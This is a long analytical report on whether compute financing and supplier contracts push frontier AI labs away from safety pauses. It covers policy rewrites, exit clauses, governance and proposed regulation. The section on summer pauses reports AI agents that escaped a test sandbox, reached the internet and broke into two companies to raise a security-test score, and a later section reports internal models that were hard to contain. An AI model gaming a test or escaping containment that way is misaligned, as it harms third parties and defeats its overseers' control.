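Both labs wrote exceptions for competition into their policies before they signed their largest supplier deals. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. By 2025 it had broadened the exception. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that doing so would add little to the total risk. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

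In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests and releases dangerous models. Under the clause, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

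Neither clause would let a lab cut safeguards only because it was short of money. If OpenAI's revenue collapsed while its rivals behaved carefully, its clause would not apply. In practice this limit may matter less, since a lab short of money could probably find a careless rival to point to.

OpenAI's clause also came five months before Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent and six months before the AMD deal. OpenAI had announced its Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, so it already expected to spend heavily, but competition is still the simpler explanation for the clause.

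### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the company's promise to pause with two lists. One contains the safeguards that Anthropic will put in place whatever other labs do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. The table shows how the wording on pausing changed.

| Date of the policy | Anthropic's words | When they apply |
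|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models |
| May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | If a model in training matches one that needs level 3 security |
| February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | To the recommendations for the whole industry |
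| July 2026 | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | In cases that its remaining commitments do not cover |

Anthropic kept its existing protections and said it would maintain or improve the level 3 safeguards. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. But a company can always do that, so the change gave outsiders no new commitment to hold it to.

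Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be vague. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, it said the political climate was hostile to regulation. Third, it doubted that one company could meet the highest security standards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described the top standard as "currently not possible".

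The company was blunter with journalists. It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company did not mention suppliers in any of these explanations, but it would be unlikely to admit publicly that it had weakened a safety policy to pay one.

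According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much. The Wall Street Journal's explanation was competitive pressure, which Mowshowitz thought left a lot out but did not seem wrong.

The promises that Anthropic kept are the best public clue to why it rewrote its policy. It still commits to delaying development in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, and when it has strong evidence that all competitors that could soon do so have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In both cases Anthropic could slow down without letting a careless rival take the lead, but it would still owe the same payments. In the invented example of two labs, a joint pause still left each lab $3 billion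 a year short. A company that rewrote its policy mainly to make sure it could meet its payments would have had little reason to keep these promises.

However, these commitments may constrain Anthropic very little. To apply them, it would need good information about its rivals' unreleased models, which it admits it will often lack. If they never apply, Anthropic can take on any amount of debt without breaking them.

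The timing partly supports the money explanation. In November 2025 Anthropic announced about $80 billion of spending on compute, roughly nine times its annual revenue. Within two months of the February 2026 rewrite, it had signed its loan agreement with Broadcom and its ten-year contract with Amazon. It would have been awkward to sign such contracts while promising to stop training if safeguards fell behind. But the push for a rewrite inside Anthropic began about a year before the rewrite, when the company's spending commitments were much smaller.

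Money may still have mattered indirectly. If the old policy had required security that no company can yet achieve, Anthropic might have had to stop training for years, with no set date to resume. In February its bills were growing much faster than its savings, though the November share sale has since given it enough cash to survive a long pause. Competition alone would have made a pause of several years unattractive, and large fixed bills would have made it unaffordable unless Anthropic's existing models brought in much more money.

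### Holding back Mythos

Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic restricted access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos. On 7 April 2026 it revealed that the unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Instead of selling the model to everyone, Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software.

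On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most customers had therefore waited about nine weeks.

The obvious explanation for withholding Mythos is that it was dangerous. In its June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding them, so the model may have been somewhat less alarming than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Calling a product too powerful to sell also brings publicity, but Anthropic could have had both publicity and sales by releasing the model with a warning.

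Anthropic withheld Mythos, its best product, in the same month that it signed its largest contract with Amazon. This is good evidence against a crude version of the lock-in claim, in which a lab that owes its suppliers billions has to sell every model as soon as it is ready.

But the decision put little strain on Anthropic's finances. Its revenue more than doubled that quarter without general sales of Mythos. Giving scarce chips to Mythos would have left fewer for its other models. Its lead over rivals also reduced the risk that customers would leave. A lab with flat revenue and a rival already selling an equivalent model would lose far more by waiting nine weeks, and no lab in that position has publicly made the same choice.

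Anthropic also kept the model, so employees could continue using it and researchers could continue training its successors. The restriction protected the public from malicious customers but did little to reduce the dangers of possessing the model, which Anthropic's 2023 policy had treated as a separate problem.

### A summer of short pauses and a petition

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. The agents broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a security test. Altman said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later told the podcast Invest Like the Best that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself.

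OpenAI's two-week stop and Anthropic's pause of several weeks after its own incidents are the only known cases in which leading labs have interrupted training for safety. Both labs owed their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars at the time, and neither waited for its rivals to stop, so financial obligations and competition did not prevent these pauses. But the pauses were short and partial, and each followed an embarrassing incident that the lab had to investigate anyway. Even a lab with very weak finances could do the same, since a few weeks' delay costs little compared with a year's bills.

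On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories eventually numbered 1,324, according to Willison, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder pointed out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause.

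Both companies endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Some employees went further. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the expected surge in AI progress to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Many of them probably own shares in their employers, and so would lose money in a slowdown. They still supported the kind of measure that a lab locked in by its debts should most want to avoid.

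The petition's signatories asked for the means to slow down later, though, and the companies that endorsed it lost no revenue by doing so. In the same month, OpenAI was negotiating for the ten-gigawatt Ohio campus, and in August Nvidia signed its guarantee.

The lease does not show that OpenAI was insincere, because the company could use the whole campus to serve paying customers while slowing its research, as IFP's version of pacing would require. A slowdown that also reduced demand for its products would be harder for OpenAI. It has taken on a 20-year lease with no published provision for that case, while asking the government to prepare for a slowdown.

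Axios also named the money at stake as an obstacle, and it included much more than the labs' contracts. By its account, about 40 percent of the US stock market's value depends on expectations about AI. A government could therefore hesitate to order a slowdown even if every lab could afford one.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had to reassure both potential shareholders and people worried about its models. As Mowshowitz read it, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz also thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal company.

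Anthropic warned investors that it decides on each model case by case, and that after assessing a model it may delay the release, restrict access or keep the model off general sale (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). This is modest evidence that suppliers have not forbidden a pause. A contract that stopped Anthropic from withholding a dangerous model would matter a great deal to investors, so the company would probably have had to disclose it. The reported terms of the contracts that Anthropic published contain no such ban, though they include Google's blacked-out revenue targets.

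Anthropic again gives competition as its reason for refusing to act alone. But in the prospectus it also warns that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. Either concern could be enough to dissuade a board that was considering a pause.

### Who can order a pause at Anthropic

Several people and bodies share the power to slow Anthropic down. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing its models and explaining whether the benefits justify the dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve the report and make the final decision on whether to go ahead.

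| Who | Power over a pause | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can stop training or a release, and decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer whether to proceed | Answers to the board |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves the Risk Report with the chief executive, and approves relevant decisions on development and release | Is an employee of the company |
| Board of directors | Can instruct or replace the chief executive | Usually learns of a Risk Report after its approval |
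| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chooses most of the directors, and can demand an outside review of a Risk Report | Has no stated power to order a pause itself |

The board and the Trust have a stronger role in one case, when Anthropic concludes that the industry's risks are high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to them. Management then cannot go ahead under the policy unless both bodies explicitly approve the report. This rule covers the use of competition as an excuse to continue, but the policy has no equivalent rule for money. If the chief executive decided against a pause because of its cost, the policy would not require anyone else to approve that reasoning.

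The Trust's members have the least to gain from fast growth. Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested, with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. But the Trust acts mainly through the directors it elects, and replacing enough of them to change a decision could take months. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. According to Mowshowitz, they can also overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Founders and employees know the risks better than most people, but they also own much of the company.

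Ordinary investors can do little to enforce the Trust's terms. Sharma notes that outside shareholders who want to sue over them must together hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep those votes until the case ends. Sharma also asks how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust, and who would ensure that management had the necessary approvals before acting.

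Anthropic's legal form helps a little. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This would give directors a legal defence if shareholders complained about an expensive pause, but the law does not oblige them to order one.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Anthropic gives deployment partnerships as an example but does not say whether the review covers its compute contracts, which would affect the cost of a pause far more.

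### Models kept inside in November

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both labs had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had found the stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

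Both labs still had huge compute bills to pay, and selling the stronger models would have brought in revenue and might have won customers from a rival. Concern about the risks seems to have outweighed these incentives, at least for a time. That concern may have been self-interested, since a lab whose model broke into its customers' systems could face lawsuits, new laws and a loss of business.

OpenAI's decision to hold back its best models is more informative than Anthropic's, because OpenAI was still making heavy losses, while Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. If the lab with less time before its money runs out can do this, the need to pay its bills does not yet determine what it releases. But the evidence comes from employees and brief company statements, and does not show how long the labs had held the models back or whether they had planned to sell them by November.

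Withholding a model also does not stop the spending on its successor. Both labs can use their internal models to speed up research, which Anthropic has told investors is central to its plans. But a lab that pays to train models without selling them will run out of money sooner. That gives it a financial reason to stop training models it cannot sell, and also a reason to release the ones it has. Which reason is stronger would depend partly on whether the lab expects to solve the safety problem before it runs short of money.

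### Evidence that would implicate the financing

So far, no public evidence shows that a lab refused a pause, released a model early or weakened a safety policy because of what it owed its suppliers. The financing may still have influenced such decisions, since a lab would probably keep that reason private. Outsiders know how Lucent treated Winstar mainly because a lawsuit brought the two companies' emails into court years later.

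Board papers would be the most direct evidence of whether payments owed to vendors had kept a lab from pausing. For example, minutes could show that the safety staff asked for a six-month pause, the finance chief presented its effect on payments to Google or Oracle, and the directors refused for that reason. Minutes that mentioned only rival labs would be evidence of competitive pressure instead. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such papers. Anthropic's shareholders may be able to obtain some of them, because Delaware law lets investors with a proper purpose inspect certain board records.

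Contract terms could show that a lab was under pressure even if nobody's motives were known. A clause that treated a training pause as a default would be strong evidence, as would payments that depended on the release of a new model. The closest known term is Google's right to make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. The revenue targets are redacted, but if Anthropic could reach them only with its next model, the financing would have given it a reason to release that model on time. OpenAI has more reason than Anthropic to worry about its bills, but it is harder to check because most of its contracts remain private.

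Google DeepMind offers a rough comparison with Anthropic. Its parent company pays for AI out of its other profits and makes its own chips, so DeepMind does not need a supplier's money to stay in business. Yet its chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no lab can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Competition is therefore enough to make a lab refuse to do so, even when it has no debts to a supplier. That weakens the case that financing caused Anthropic's change of policy, though bills could still add to the pressure at a poorer lab.

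The summer's pauses are weak evidence the other way. OpenAI, which has committed to more compute relative to its revenue than Anthropic, stopped some training for two weeks, while Anthropic stopped some for several weeks. We might expect this difference if financial pressure shortens pauses. But there are only two cases, the incidents were different, and neither company has said how much of its training it stopped.

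The timing of releases might be more revealing. Winstar's purchases bunched in the last month of each quarter, when Lucent needed sales. If labs repeatedly cut safety testing short just before a funding milestone or a large payment, and tested for longer at other times, the pattern would be hard to explain by competition alone. Researchers would need to know how long each model spent in testing and the dates of the milestones, which the companies mostly keep secret.

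An agreed slowdown would be the clearest test of whether the contracts lock labs into scaling. If governments imposed the same limits on every leading lab, competition would give them little reason to object, at least in participating countries. If Google accepted the limits while OpenAI and its suppliers asked for exemptions so that OpenAI could pay its bills, the contracts would be the most likely reason.

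## Terms and rules that would make a pause affordable

Labs could more easily accept a slowdown if they did not have to keep paying for compute they had stopped using. Contracts could let labs leave early or pay later, labs could cover the bills from savings, or governments could change what labs owe. Each remedy costs somebody money, usually a supplier or its lenders, who would have reasons to refuse.

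### Exit clauses and the SpaceX contract

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the best-known compute contract with an easy exit. Under the original terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Leaving would therefore have cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion in rent over the notice period.

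The two companies have since enlarged the deal and made it harder to leave quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus put the total at up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December. There are now two agreements, and neither side can give notice on the first until January 2027 or on the second until March 2027. If Anthropic decided in early December 2026 to leave, it would pay rent on the first until about April and on the second until about the end of May. That would cost between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the rent is split between them.

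SpaceX wanted the short notice period. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in May. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was scarce. Musk said in November that SpaceX was earning $50 billion a year on a $35 billion investment, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). At that rate, rent repays the investment in under nine months, before running costs, while the hypothetical neocloud, which spent $10 billion on chips to earn $3 billion a year, would need more than three years.

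SpaceX gives other customers similar exit terms. Google pays it $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). SpaceX could probably replace one departing customer. But if an agreed slowdown led Anthropic and Google to leave together, SpaceX could lose more than half its revenue, based on the share reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

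An exit clause that either side can use also puts the lab at risk. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if new state governors slowed data-centre construction, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic the same chips at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause worked both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap. A lab that had paused training would need fewer chips and could resist a price rise more easily, but it would still need enough to serve its customers. An exit clause that only the lab could use would be safer for it.

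Most suppliers could not offer SpaceX's terms, because a lender would be unlikely to fund a building whose only tenant could leave after three months. By June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, notes that other companies can finance the capacity because Anthropic has promised to pay for it.

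### Ordering chips later

A lab can keep some flexibility by committing to buildings early and ordering chips later. Anthropic does this in its Anthropic Direct programme, delaying chip orders until it knows more about what it needs, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a large site, so a lab that paused before ordering chips would avoid most of that expense. It could still be paying the rest for many years, because some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years.

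The $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments that are conditional or that one side can terminate may help less than it seems, because some of the conditions depend on the supplier's circumstances and Anthropic cannot use them to pause. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with Lambda, a neocloud, ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building.

### What OpenAI would owe CoreWeave

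Long-term contracts usually contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a company that cannot perform because of something outside its control, such as a war, a flood or a government order. Some also have a change-of-law clause, which sets out who pays if a new law makes the contract illegal or more expensive to carry out. Neither normally excuses a customer that could pay but no longer wants the goods.

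OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave shows how such terms would apply to a pause. The companies signed their *Master Services Agreement* in May 2025, and it is public except for redactions and the separate order forms. CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its OpenAI contracts at up to about $22.4 billion.

The force majeure clause in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave covers "government actions or restrictions", but it does not excuse either side from paying. OpenAI stops owing fees only for services that CoreWeave fails to deliver. The published text has no general change-of-law clause.

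| What happens | Does OpenAI still owe the fees? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training by choice | Yes |
| A law stops OpenAI from training larger models, but CoreWeave's chips are still available | Probably yes |
| A regulator or court orders CoreWeave to suspend the service | No, unless OpenAI caused the order by breaking the contract |
| Another government action prevents CoreWeave from delivering | No, and after 30 days OpenAI can end the order |

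The cost of a legal pause would therefore depend on whether the law applied to the lab or the data centre. If it restricted the lab, OpenAI would keep paying for chips it could use only for other work. If it shut down the data centre, CoreWeave would lose the income and still owe its lenders.

OpenAI also has few ways to leave the contract by choice. Under the published terms, either side can end it only if the other commits a serious breach or becomes insolvent. OpenAI can use the chips to serve its own customers, but it needs CoreWeave's agreement to rent them to anyone else. If OpenAI stops paying and CoreWeave ends the contract, CoreWeave must try to find new users for the servers and deduct what they pay from OpenAI's debt. OpenAI must also warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay within the next four months, so CoreWeave would learn early if a long pause was straining OpenAI's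 finances.

The *Master Services Agreement* that CoreWeave signed with Meta in December 2023 is harsher than its contract with OpenAI. Force majeure protects only CoreWeave, and if Meta defaults and CoreWeave ends the contract, Meta owes all the remaining fees, minus whatever CoreWeave earns from the servers. OpenAI's better terms suggest that a large customer can negotiate. But one of CoreWeave's loan agreements, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, refers specifically to its March 2025 contract with OpenAI, so CoreWeave might need its lenders' permission to soften the terms.

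### The price of a pause clause

The main objection to flexible contracts is that suppliers charge for flexibility. A lab that could easily exit its contracts would get less compute for its money, or less compute altogether, and its rivals could overtake it.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the premium for short-term compute. The company blamed its $5 billion of short-term compute for most of the fall in its adjusted operating margin from 19 to 15 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Four percent of that quarter's revenue is about $680 million, so if the whole fall came from the higher price, Anthropic paid about 16 percent more than it would have under long contracts. The true premium could be higher, because Anthropic was using its other compute more efficiently, or lower, because part of the fall may have come from buying more compute.

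A clause that applied only to safety pauses should cost less than a general right to leave. The hypothetical neocloud earns $3 billion a year in rent from a lab on a five-year contract. Suppose the contract lets the lab stop paying once, for up to six months, if it halts training for safety reasons. A full six-month pause would cost the neocloud $1.5 billion. If the chance that the lab uses the clause is one in ten, the expected loss is $150 million, or $30 million a year, which the neocloud could cover by raising the rent 1 percent.

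Now suppose the lab can leave for any reason after the first year. It will leave if rents fall, because it can rent the same chips elsewhere for less. If there is a one-in-three chance that rents fall by 30 percent, the neocloud could lose $900 million a year for four years, and the expected loss is $1.2 billion. Spread over all five years, that is $240 million a year, or 8 percent of the rent.

A lab might abuse a safety clause by declaring a safety pause to cover for weak sales. The contract could discourage this by requiring the lab to stop all frontier training, including on other suppliers' chips, and to let an outside auditor check. It could also require the lab to pay the missed rent later with interest. At 9 percent, paying $1.5 billion one year late would cost an extra $135 million. A lab that was losing customers would gain little from stopping work on its next model to delay a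 bill.

Even if the clause was cheap on average, the neocloud could not go six months without rent unless its lenders also agreed to wait for payment or a richer company covered the rent in the meantime. A chipmaker that already guarantees the lab's rent could cover it and collect from the lab afterwards.

Suppliers would have to agree to add such a clause to an existing contract. Labs have the most bargaining power when they are buying more, as Anthropic was when it amended its SpaceX agreements between May and October. The amended agreements included more compute and a later exit. No lab has announced a clause that suspends payment during a safety pause, so suppliers have not had to quote a price for one.

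### The 90-day test

A lab can also prepare for a pause without its suppliers' consent by saving enough to pay them. Sharma proposes that a company's finance chief calculate the effects of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The calculation would cover continuing compute bills, promises to customers, cash, forecasts to investors and employees' pay. Sharma describes the 90 days as a stress test, not a universal standard.

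Anthropic would pass the test easily. Ninety days of compute in the year from October 2026 cost about $17.4 billion, and its other cash expenses add about $4.6 billion. Even if Anthropic earned nothing, the total of $22 billion would be less than a tenth of the roughly $249.5 billion it held after selling shares in November. OpenAI would find the test harder. If a delay eliminated three months of growth like that of the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would forgo about $3.3 billion of revenue on top of its usual losses.

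A three-month test is too easy for a lab that may need a year to solve a safety problem. The test also needs repeating, because the length of pause Anthropic can afford will shrink as its bills rise. A six-month pause from late 2027 would use about $34 billion of its cash if revenue stayed flat. If Anthropic borrowed that sum as a reserve at 8.5 percent and earned 4 percent on it in safe investments, the net cost would be about $1.5 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of its average compute bill in those years.

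The harder problem is keeping the money for a pause. A board that wants to grow can spend a reserve on chips, and Anthropic no longer promises to hold one. If it set one aside, it could require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval before spending it on anything other than a pause. Some shareholders would object to the idle cash, but suppliers would probably welcome the reserve because it would leave their contracts unchanged and make payment more likely.

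Sharma's other two conditions concern authority. Boards should decide in advance who can order a pause and who can overrule it, require that the reasons be recorded before the release, and punish managers who bypass the rules. Companies that buy AI should also ask for the right to end their contracts if the lab weakens its promised protections. A lab that cut safety work to protect its revenue could then lose some of that revenue.

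### Disclosure and limits on guarantees

Better disclosure would show regulators and investors which labs could afford to pause, though it would not change what any lab owes. Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, wants the SEC to make cloud companies report the share of their cloud revenue that comes from businesses they have funded. Lee thinks the SEC could do this under its existing powers. Cloud companies would probably resist, because investors might trust their growth less.

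However, a single percentage could be misleading, because all of Amazon's sales to Anthropic would count as revenue from a funded customer even though Amazon's investment covers only part of them. Amazon would give a clearer picture by reporting both how much it has invested in Anthropic and how much Anthropic has spent with it.

The SpaceX contract is an example of another gap in the disclosure rules. US companies must publish an ordinary business contract if they substantially depend on it. In June, SpaceX argued that it did not have to publish its Anthropic agreements, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. In the third quarter, one customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. Cape Fear Advisors note that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, but the new terms became public through Anthropic's prospectus. An exit clause that makes a pause cheaper can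 therefore also help a supplier keep the contract private.

Regulators could also ask each lab to publish what a 90-day pause and a one-year pause would cost, which contracts it could cancel, and any supplier funding it would lose. Anthropic has already published much of this. OpenAI has not, and because it is a private company, Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring the disclosure. A lab with a short runway would object that disclosure would raise its borrowing costs.

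Lee also wants the government to test independently whether demand is real before subsidising AI infrastructure. Third, Lee proposes that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators, run stress tests on the links between AI companies. One test could assume that the two largest labs stop training for six months.

Limits on guarantees would reduce future commitments more directly. Banking rules already restrict how much a large bank can risk on one customer, and a similar rule could cap what a chipmaker guarantees for one lab. Labs would then have to sign smaller leases or pay higher interest. Chipmakers, developers and labs would all have reasons to oppose the cap. The cap would not release labs from leases they had already signed, and cancelling existing guarantees would hurt lenders who had relied on them. Regulators could more easily restrict unused options,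 such as Nvidia's right to support another 3.8 gigawatts in Ohio.

Some guarantees could make it easier for a lab to pause. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes a $6.3 billion order under which Nvidia has agreed to pay, until April 2032, for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. If that promise also covered capacity that a lab handed back during a safety pause, CoreWeave would have less reason to refuse to take it back. Nvidia would then bear the cost, so it would probably want a fee or a strict limit on the length of the pause.

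### Slowdowns ordered by law

A law or international agreement that slowed every lab would ease the competitive pressure that the employees' petition described, but the labs would still have bills to pay. Labs would prefer limits on how much data centres may run, because terms like those in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave would then excuse them from paying. Suppliers and lenders would prefer limits on training.

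Congress could also order suppliers to accept late payment. In March 2020 it let homeowners with federally backed mortgages postpone their payments for up to 180 days, and then for another 180. The homeowners still owed the money, and the companies that collected the payments often had to keep paying investors in the meantime, so a government agency offered some of these companies emergency loans. Neoclouds would be in the same position if a law let labs delay their rent, and the government might have to lend to them too.

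Such a law would work better at the federal level than the state level, because the US Constitution restricts states from weakening existing contracts. Suppliers could still challenge a federal law in court and demand compensation. An international agreement would need each country to pass similar rules for its own data centres, and Axios reported that US officials already worry that slowing down would help China.

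Governments could avoid much of this dispute by ordering the kind of pause the AI Futures Project suggested, in which labs sell the freed compute to customers. A payment delay or cash reserve would then have to cover only the capacity the labs could not sell.
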